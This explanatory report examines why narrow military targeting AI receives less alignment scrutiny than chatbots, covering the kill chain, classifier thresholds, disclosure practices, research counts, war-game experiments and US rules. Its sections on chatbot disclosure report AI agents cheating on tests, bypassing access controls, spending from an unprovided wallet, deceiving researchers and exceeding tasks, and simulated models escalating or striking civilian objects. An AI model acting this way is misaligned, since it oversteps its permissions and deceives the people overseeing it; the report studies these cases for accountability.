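# Why Narrow Military Decision-Support AI Gets Less Alignment Scrutiny Than Chatbots

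## What military decision-support AI does and what alignment means

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, such as a target, which a person then approves or rejects. Armies have used such software for decades. Early versions followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same figures always produce the same answer, and an engineer can check the formula. Newer systems contain models that have learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to follow how such a model gets from input to output.

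Military decision-support systems filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions, including whom or what to attack, according to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Armies want these systems so they can process large volumes of data and act faster. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video, enough to occupy 2,000 analysts full-time for a year. When soldiers in Ukraine coordinated artillery missions by hand, an observer who had spotted a target could wait 15 to 20 minutes or longer for the guns to open fire, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's explainer *What is the kill chain*.

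Many of the models in these systems are narrow, meaning engineers built each for a single task, such as recognising vehicles or scoring people.

### The kill chain in six stages

The kill chain is the series of steps a military takes to gather data, to find, choose and strike a target, and to assess the result. Each army divides it differently. Airwars, a nonprofit that studies civilian harm in war, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, divide it into six stages in Airwars' interactive story *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* (July 2026). The attack is fictional because real systems are secret, so the story cannot show how often anything goes wrong. It does show which kind of model does which job. Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

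The first step is gathering data. Suppose an army is watching a town across the border, using algorithms to scan satellite images for changes. In a month they flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Two kinds of neural network suit this work. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image to detect edges, then shapes, then whole objects. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it. If it was trained on ordinary scenes, it rebuilds unusual ones badly, so a large error flags an image as unusual. An unusual scene isn't necessarily hostile, and Airwars warns that these models can struggle to separate threats from ordinary variation in the surroundings.

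In the surveillance stage, the army tracks every phone that enters the area around the centre. One phone sends a text message, which is translated by a large language model (a general-purpose model trained on text, the kind behind chatbots). The words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

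Next, the system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo and rates from 1 to 10 how likely he is to belong to the enemy force. He gets a seven, the cut-off. Airwars says such ratings come from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. For the analysis of a person's contacts, it names random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. The evidence on Christo includes a few social media posts, six phone calls in two weeks to members of the enemy force, and three camera sightings near a base. The analyst has three minutes to review it, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Lavender, the Israeli army's system for scoring people in Gaza, reportedly produced similar ratings.

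To select targets, a drone films the community centre. Convolutional networks pick out trucks and crates in the video and label four figures as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the crates hold weapons and recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

The strike itself may involve recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, carrying information forward. Antipov (2026), in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("A human in the loop, only on paper"), a Russian news report on the project, notes that GPS jamming and radio interference can degrade these networks during drone attacks. In the last stage, assessment, software helps estimate the damage, and its estimates can also be wrong.

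By the time a person looks at Christo's file, other models have collected, translated and sorted nearly everything in it. If a model mistranslates a word, the error becomes evidence when the material is sorted.

### How a classifier works

Several of the models in that chain are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign an input to a category or give it a score.

Suppose an army wants a model that finds military trucks in drone images. People first mark each vehicle in a large collection of images as military or civilian. This takes a lot of labour. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands of people helped prepare the data for Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme. The model starts with arbitrary internal settings and gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1. A training program compares that score with the human label, adjusts the settings slightly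 to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Engineers then test the model on labelled images kept out of training.

A score is not yet a decision. Somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system will flag a vehicle. Take some invented figures: a district holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military trucks. With the threshold at 0.7, the model flags 40 of the 50 military trucks and also 95 of the 950 civilian vehicles. The ten trucks it passes over are misses. The 95 civilian vehicles are false positives, cases the system flags that do not belong to the category sought. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Yet the model has sorted 895 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could describe it as roughly 90% accurate. (A model that never flagged anything would reach 95%.)

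Raising the threshold to 0.9 might leave 25 military trucks and ten civilian vehicles on the list. Precision rises to 71%, but the system now misses half of the military trucks. For a given model, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, so whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many wrongly flagged civilians to accept for each military truck found. If the army in the Airwars story had set its cut-off at eight, the system would not have classed Christo as an enemy.

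The same model can perform far worse somewhere else. Suppose the army moves it, with the threshold still at 0.7, to a district where only five vehicles in 1,000 are military. If its error rates stay the same, it will flag four of the five along with about 100 civilian vehicles, so its precision will fall to around 4% even though the model hasn't changed. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The error rates may well rise too if the training images showed dry roads at noon and the new district has snow, or farmers who drive old army lorries. Blanchard and Bruun list failure in unfamiliar environments among the known limits of military AI, and add that people sometimes notice a fault only after it has caused serious harm.

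A large number of training images gives little protection against this. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker trained its recognition algorithm on more than 800,000 frames, equivalent to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film. They acknowledge that the developers probably chose the frames carefully, but the count alone is little indication of how many kinds of weather, terrain and vehicle the frames cover.

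A language model's errors are harder to count than those of the truck classifier, which can be wrong about a vehicle in two ways. Suppose a language model is given thirty intelligence reports about the same trucks and asked to summarise them and rank three options: strike, wait, or keep watching. The summary may contain an invented detail or leave out the one report that mentions a school bus, and the ranking may change with the wording of the request. There is no threshold to raise and no single label to compare the answer with, so somebody must work out what a good summary would contain before an evaluator can count the errors. Companies already advertise language models for writing briefings, and Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that marketed a chatbot to help choose the munition for destroying a target.

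### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. If such a weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two on this basis, but they also show how easily one machine can switch between these roles. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

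Critics hold that the line means little even when a person presses the button. In Democracy Now!'s interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called it "pretty superficial in practice" because people under time pressure tend to approve what the software proposes. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports that more than 200 civil society groups and advocates warned in June 2026 that a "human in the loop" risks becoming a rubber stamp for killing. Antipov cites a recent book on American military AI, which found that in some operations people took a direct part in only two of six stages.

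How strong this objection is depends on how long reviewers get in each deployment, whether they can see the original evidence, and how often they reject proposals. Even with identical software, an officer who checks proposals and rejects a third of them is doing a different job from one who approves every proposal within seconds. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, draws a similar conclusion and argues that the US Department of Defense should stop classifying AI by where the human sits in the loop and instead ask how much control people keep over the process. The old distinction has nonetheless led international debate to concentrate on autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may matter more.

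### Alignment, and two human errors

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its designers or operators intend, whether or not the intention is good. A scoring system that picks out exactly the people its operators want to find is aligned in this sense, even if killing those people would be a war crime. Designers and operators may also want different things. The engineers of the truck model want scores that match the training labels, while the officer who uses it wants to find trucks carrying rockets, and none of the labels recorded what a truck was carrying.

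People who use the model may trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, including following it when it is wrong, as when the analyst confirms Christo's rating with half the evidence unread. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. It can be just as deadly, because an officer might order a strike on a truck that the model had correctly scored as civilian. Testing the model alone will not reveal these faults because they lie in how a person and a model work together.

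### Three kinds of scrutiny

Suppose the truck model flags a vehicle, an officer approves the strike, and the vehicle turns out to have been carrying vegetables. Three groups of specialists might investigate, and each would ask different questions.

Engineers who do accuracy and safety testing would ask how often the model makes this mistake, in what conditions, and whether the whole system is fit for its purpose. Lawyers and humanitarian investigators would ask whether the attack was lawful, whom it harmed and who must answer for it, which they can do without examining the software. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's own assessments of civilian harm and found that the assessors had not investigated the technology used to choose targets. Alignment scrutiny is research and testing to find out whether a system's behaviour departs from what people intended, and why. Here it would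 mean finding out what the model had learned to respond to (perhaps canvas covers, or tyre tracks in mud) and how the labels and the training goal rewarded that.

There is already a lot of legal writing on these systems, as Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes. Alignment is hard to separate from safety testing. Blanchard and Bruun use an international standard that defines reliability as functioning as intended, for a given time and in a given environment, which sounds much like alignment. The difference in practice is that an accuracy test normally assumes the labels are correct and counts the system's disagreements with them, while an alignment researcher also asks whether the labels captured what people wanted.

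Khlaaf would object to this way of dividing the work. She was a safety engineer in nuclear defence and aviation before she joined OpenAI, and she accuses AI companies of "reinventing safety" by replacing questions about reliability and fitness for purpose with questions about whether a model is autonomous or has intentions. She argues that AI does only what people build it to do, and that talking about a machine's intentions lets its makers escape blame. Her warning about responsibility is fair. But she also grants that developers may specify a task imprecisely, and the gap between the task they specified and the one they meant is a central subject of alignment research, whether or not anybody credits the model with intentions.

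Lawyers and humanitarian organisations closely watch the models that help armies choose whom to strike, but these models receive much less alignment scrutiny than chatbots. The question is why, and whether there is a good reason for the difference.

Military platforms have begun to combine chatbot models with narrow decision-support systems. Opinio Juris describes the integration of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, and cites reports that Anthropic's Claude has also been part of it. Khlaaf recounts an Associated Press investigation in which a language model translating intercepted Arabic for the Israeli army confused "payment" with "payload", an error that put people on a target list before someone caught it. A platform may now contain both a general-purpose model that its developer has tested at length as a chatbot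 and a vehicle classifier with a wholly different history. Wood and colleagues urge people to discuss particular systems and their tasks instead of "AI" in general, which for a platform like Maven means asking about each model separately.

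## How much research, testing and disclosure each kind of system gets

Much more is publicly known about the language model inside a platform like Maven than about the vehicle classifier. Developers often publish ways their chatbot models have failed in testing, and outside organisations have run their own tests. Human rights organisations are still asking armies to reveal what part software that scores people or identifies vehicles plays in attacks. Armies keep much of their testing secret, so outsiders can't measure the full difference between the two kinds of system. Counts of published papers and disclosed incidents can give a rough idea, but every count is incomplete.

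### What chatbot developers publish

When a leading AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what faults it found. These cards can be frank. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against what its user wanted. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or using websites. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for a single model, Mythos Preview. METR found another 18 in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies reported the remaining two anonymously.

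The 44 cases can't be read as a rate. METR picked the 18 from its own tests because they looked interesting, after a quick review turned up more than 100 instances of cheating. It also warns that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

OpenAI now also reports individual cases. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. A month later the total had reached 19, according to Fortune journalist Emily Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included several doubts about whether this was ethical. A second model, which was grading the work, did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In another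 case, on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had never given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

Outsiders can learn from the reports what the task was, what the model did, what reasoning it wrote down and what the company changed afterwards. But the reports are voluntary and often late. Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them.

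In early September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki for software developers, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework. The researchers could reconstruct the posts because the evidence was on a public website, whereas a targeting system's records are kept on military networks.

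Alignment tests can also stop a release. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been preparing to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal account of the internal tests, in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI set the bar and judged the result itself, so this was not independent oversight, but the public learned within days that the tests had stopped the release.

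Extensive testing does not make a chatbot model fit for use in war, because the tests may not cover the job an army gives it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that the tests AI companies run on their general-purpose models depart from long-established military standards and often have little relevance to defence. They add that safety claims based on guesses about a model's "intent" could help to justify the use of risky systems. A system card might describe at length how a model behaved when testers asked it for help with a cyberattack, but not how accurately it translates an intercepted phone call in a regional dialect.

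### What is public about targeting systems

A system card for the truck classifier would need to explain who labelled the training images and by what rules. It would give the classifier's precision at the threshold the army uses, and the terrain and weather in which engineers had checked it. The most useful part for alignment would be any investigation of what the model responds to, such as the shape of a truck or the mud around it.

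The people who follow these systems most closely are asking for much less than that. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, calls on states to be open about the role of AI in their use of force and its effects on civilians. The civil society statement of the same month, backed by more than 200 groups and advocates, asks states to disclose how they are currently using AI in hostilities, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026). Armed forces frequently withhold details of their systems, including the training data, on national security grounds. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of a United Nations advisory body on AI, argues in a post about targeting software on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog that this makes outside monitoring futile.

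Human Rights Watch accepts that armies test what they buy, but argues that they are deploying AI faster than they can test it and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Testing is difficult partly because the mathematical methods that can sometimes prove a conventional program will behave as specified are hard to apply to a model that has learned statistical patterns. Engineers rely mostly on simulations and field trials, which provide only partial evidence of how the model will behave. Data from one war may also be unsuitable for testing a system that an army will use in a different war, which is again a problem of distribution shift.

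An army may have spent months testing its scoring system, found a serious fault and fixed it without disclosing it. That would be real scrutiny, and might even be alignment scrutiny under another name. But outsiders couldn't check the work, and researchers who study the same kind of fault in civilian models couldn't learn from it. Because outsiders know so little about these systems, they can't tell from the public record how much testing the systems have had.

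### Incident databases

Several incident databases exclude narrow systems by design, which makes them a poor basis for comparing the two kinds of system. METR's catalogue, for example, counts only agents that act against their users' intentions. If a classifier flagged a farmer's lorry as a military truck, the catalogue would not include the mistake, even if it led to a death, because the classifier would have returned a high score rather than taken an action.

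People who design reporting systems often draw a similar boundary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine case studies and sets out seven choices that designers must make, including who must report, whether they may stay anonymous and what happens after a report. These choices would matter just as much for a targeting system, but the framework is for events caused by general-purpose AI, and a model that only scores people for links to an armed group is not general-purpose.

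The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a broader monitor that collects incidents and hazards from news articles. A strike that relied on a faulty target list could appear there if a journalist reported the software's part in it. One entry, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), covers research by OpenAI, which found that flawed training data could give a model harmful patterns of behaviour and worked out how to detect and reverse them. The monitor recorded this as a possible source of harm.

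A company that publishes a study of its own model's faults can add to its incident count, while an army that publishes nothing adds to its count only when someone else finds out. Differences in incident counts would therefore reflect who discloses as much as whose systems go wrong. If anything, the long list of chatbot incidents suggests that chatbots get a lot of scrutiny.

### Counts of research papers

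The largest recent count of research, Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract, to find out whether AI safety research deals with racism. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Of the 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, 761 were about interpretability, which studies how a model arrives at its output. Another 422 were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to expose its faults, and 398 were about training models to be aligned. More than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them. Silva links this change to the field's move towards large language models.

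The count has no category for military uses, so it doesn't show how many of these papers concern military targeting. The closest category is surveillance and policing, with 27 papers, which Silva files under ethics. Only 0.8% of the safety papers, about 17, drew on evidence from deployed systems of any kind, and 0.4% audited one. Most chatbot research consists of running models through automated tests, so the attention chatbots get at these conferences is less practical than the totals suggest.

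Some of the gap in safety research also comes from how safety is defined. Suppose one researcher finds that a few painted stripes stop a classifier from recognising a truck, and another finds that a string of odd characters makes a chatbot ignore its rules. Both have shown that a small, deliberate change to the input can make a model fail, but under Silva's rules the chatbot paper counts as safety and the truck paper as reliability, a separate category for narrow models. Silva chose the rules to match how AI companies now use the word "safety", and acknowledges the effect. An earlier count by Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers they had classed as safety, Silva put 27% under safety and 31% under reliability.

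Some of that reliability research addresses questions an alignment researcher would ask about the truck model, such as why it fails on unfamiliar images. An older review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), shows this more clearly. For that review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases in November 2023 and ended up with 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers (wrong labels, corrupted images and inputs unlike anything in the training data). The review also mapped which terms appeared together, and one of the four clusters concerned models that learn from labelled examples, mainly classifiers. That cluster included random forests, which Airwars names as a tool for analysing a person's contacts.

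People who say they are working on safety have given narrow models plenty of attention, but this review is limited evidence of that. One of its search terms was "robust", which almost certainly brought in a lot of work on noisy data. The search also took place before most of the growth in chatbot research. In Silva's count, safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out papers whose findings applied only to one specific use, which could easily exclude a study of a targeting system. The papers in their review mostly use classifiers to study general methods. A technique for coping with wrong labels might help the engineers of a system like Lavender, but a paper about the technique wouldn't reveal whether Lavender's labels were wrong.

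Other surveys focus on general-purpose models, so they provide little information about narrow ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers work from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. A paper on recognising tanks in satellite images would not be in the sample. It assigns 255 of 1,272 company papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%) to safety and reliability. Companies put most of that effort into alignment and into testing and evaluation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which tries to establish agreement on what safety researchers should work on next, also focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so.

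The counts suggest that researchers have studied the general weaknesses of classifiers for years, while recent work labeled as safety research is largely about language models. Studies of actual targeting systems do not appear as a category in the counts, and there is no way to tell from them how many classified studies exist.

### Experiments with simulated wars

Language models also dominate a prominent line of experiments on AI and military decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three of them (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) act as countries in a simulated conflict. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, each lasting several turns, across three regions of the world. One measure counted the models' attacks on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and another counted attacks on dual-use objects, such as a power station that serves both a city and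 a base. A third, adapted from military doctrine, gave a simulated value for civilian casualties.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini's 0.90. The average casualty value the models accepted also rose during a crisis, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to take. The gap between Llama and Gemini makes that conclusion reasonable, at least for unmodified models.

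Other experiments concern escalation. In a study by Rivera and colleagues, language models played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every model they tried was prone to sudden escalation. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, then tested whether an ordinary user could prevent this. For *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they reran the war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain.

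They tried lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions. One version gave some background on how conflicts escalate. Another told the model to write down a plan for balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary before it chose an action. A third told it to write down ways to de-escalate before choosing. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. The results below are averages per country over ten runs.

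| Version of the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original instructions | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Background on escalation added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Planning instruction added | 4.61 | 28% |
| De-escalation instruction added | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear action in any run. The countries still grew more hostile over the two weeks, but their average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it.

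Elbaum and Panter take this as evidence that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs per version can't support that conclusion. The experiment does show that the model's aggression depended heavily on its setup. If a few dozen words can cut the score by more than half, other wording might raise it, which they didn't test. They acknowledge that the scoring also ignores whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that disarmed immediately would look successful.

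Elbaum and Panter also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues, who tested seven language models on 400 geopolitical scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when told to act as the United States or the United Kingdom.

These results may not carry over to systems that armies actually use, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how proprietary military versions would behave. An army may retrain a model on its own data, restrict the options it can suggest, and have an officer review its suggestions before a strike. The simulations leave out that officer, so they can't show how many bad suggestions a person would catch. The models are also old. OpenAI had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-6 by September 2026, and a newer model might do better or worse.

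Even a perfect war game with language models would not test narrow systems such as the truck classifier. The classifier doesn't choose between negotiation and war, and it takes no written instructions that an officer could reword to make it more cautious. If it puts a school bus on a target list, the cause may be wrong labels in its training data, a badly set threshold or a change of scenery, none of which the war game would test.

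Militaries deployed narrow systems before language models. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists military AI systems using public information from 2019 to 2024. It records Project Maven and Lavender as deployed, but Defense Llama, a language model that Scale AI adapted for military planning, only as demonstrated. Armies have since begun to use language models in targeting, and Human Rights Watch cites reports that Claude helped to identify priority targets in Iran in 2026. The experiments on language models were therefore timely, but they do not supply the missing research on the earlier classifiers.

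### Who examines targeting systems

Targeting AI has drawn attention from several organizations. Human Rights Watch has worked for more than a decade on what happens when people lose control over the use of force, and has documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza. Its June 2026 briefing focuses on decision support rather than autonomous weapons. It recommends an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put a series of safeguards in place. SIPRI published Blanchard and Bruun's study of decision support, and the Red Cross blog carried at least four other posts on military AI between October 2023 and September 2024, two of them about algorithmic bias.

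Some of this work comes close to alignment scrutiny. Human Rights Watch notes that a system's inferences may be wrong because the data is incomplete or unrepresentative, or because the step from data to conclusion is faulty. The person using the system may have no way to tell. Human Rights Watch also separates several reasons why a system can be hard to understand: the model may produce no readable account of its reasoning, the data may be undisclosed, several components may interact in unexpected ways, or the army may have classified the details. An alignment researcher would find this list useful, but Human Rights Watch wants to know whether an officer who relies on the system can still obey the law.

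Viveros Álvarez lists "misalignments" among the risks of targeting software but does not measure them. The term here covers cases where a system puts a command above important values or constraints, for example by pursuing the elimination of enemy fighters regardless of the harm to civilians. This is narrower than alignment as defined earlier, and it does not directly fit a classifier that scores people, because such a model has no command to pursue. But its developers may have trained it to find as many fighters as possible while giving little weight to civilians it flags by mistake. To find out whether a particular system has this fault, somebody would have to examine its training goal and its errors.

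*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024), by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, reviews proposed uses of AI in military decision support, describes what current models can and can't do, and recommends precautions for commanders. They presented it at a conference on AI, ethics and society, one of the ten in Silva's count, so safety work on military decision support does reach the field's main venues. However, the paper doesn't report tests of a fielded system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that AI researchers have been largely isolated from discussions of how to govern military AI, and that defence officials led the first efforts with little scientific input. They are arguing for their own profession's involvement, but their team includes a member of the US Army War College, so the complaint doesn't come only from outside the military.

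Some critics of targeting AI are not calling for more technical research on it. The groups behind the June 2026 statement, including Amnesty International, Access Now and European Digital Rights, reject the idea that technical safeguards alone could make these systems safe in current military contexts, CADE reports. They want companies to stop supplying the systems and armies to stop using them to recommend human targets. They would object even to a scoring system that did exactly what its operators intended. Better alignment scrutiny could show whether such a system finds the people its operators are looking for, but it would not address their objection.

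## What rules and official mandates leave out

Outsiders can't inspect a classified targeting system. A government can order its own army to examine one, but official rules determine whether anyone has to. The most detailed military rules cover autonomous weapons, and the main rules for civilian AI exempt armies, so often neither set covers decision support.

### The Pentagon's directive on weapons

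The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also covers semi-autonomous weapons. These weapons attack only targets an operator has selected, but their software may find possible targets, point them out and help rank them.

The armed services must design both kinds so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The testing rules are more specific. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and they must analyse unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, break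 off, or request operator input. Relevant staff should be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.

Much of this resembles alignment scrutiny. The directive is meant to make unintended engagements less likely, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It doesn't explicitly require anyone to find out what a model has learned to respond to, which might be canvas covers instead of trucks, but the duty to explain the technology could lead an engineer to check.

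Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before an army deploys them. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships from incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can trigger a new review. This is a sensible safeguard against distribution shift. If the army wanted to move a weapon from dry plains to snow, for example, officials might have to ask whether the original tests were still valid.

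The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system, so its requirements for the truck classifier depend on where the army installs the classifier.

| Where the classifier runs | Directive's testing rules | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that chooses trucks and attacks them by itself | Apply | Required, with some exceptions |
| An armed drone that points out trucks for an operator to choose from | Apply | Not required |
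| An unarmed surveillance drone | Do not apply | Not required |
| Targeting software in a command post, separate from any weapon system | Do not apply | Not required |

The model could make the same mistakes in all four places. In the command post, it might also propose more targets in a day than a single drone could attack.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that these systems have escaped attention because people mistakenly believe they preserve human judgment. According to the memo, the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. This seems right for a separate targeting platform, but too broad for a recognition model inside an armed drone.

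The boundary is also unclear, because the directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system." *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and changing the official definitions to match. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

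### The 2026 rewrite and the push for speed

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The order does not explicitly require the Pentagon to add decision support to the directive.

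There is some disagreement over how much the rules should change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. US senator Gallego (2026) was more worried about losing existing protections. In a letter to the defence secretary, he asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

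The rest of the memorandum applies much more widely than the directive. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt, which would include decision support, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives, which is close to what alignment researchers work on. It also requires agencies to prioritise research on steerability, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

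On paper, American targeting software has to meet something like an alignment requirement. But the memorandum's list of what testing must establish includes reliability and not steerability. A classifier trained on bad labels could do well on a reliability test if it consistently reproduced them. The White House also wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and make the most advanced models widely available without delay.

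In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon says it must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. That judgment might be reasonable if somebody had measured both risks, but there are no public figures for either in classified targeting systems.

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Liang reports. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it in February and March. Neither restriction would have kept Claude out of decision support, so even this well-known dispute was mostly about other uses of military AI.

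Since 2020, the Pentagon has had ethical principles for all its AI that call for testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Part of the problem is that few people are available to put them into practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were still incomplete.

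A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors this was because of other priorities, including writing guidance for generative AI. This is a small piece of direct evidence that work on chatbot-style models can take time away from oversight of other AI systems, although the officials also named other work.

### Talks at the United Nations

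Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) says the mandate of the treaty's expert group covers technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The group's job was to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that 128 states would discuss a non-binding text before the talks ended in September.

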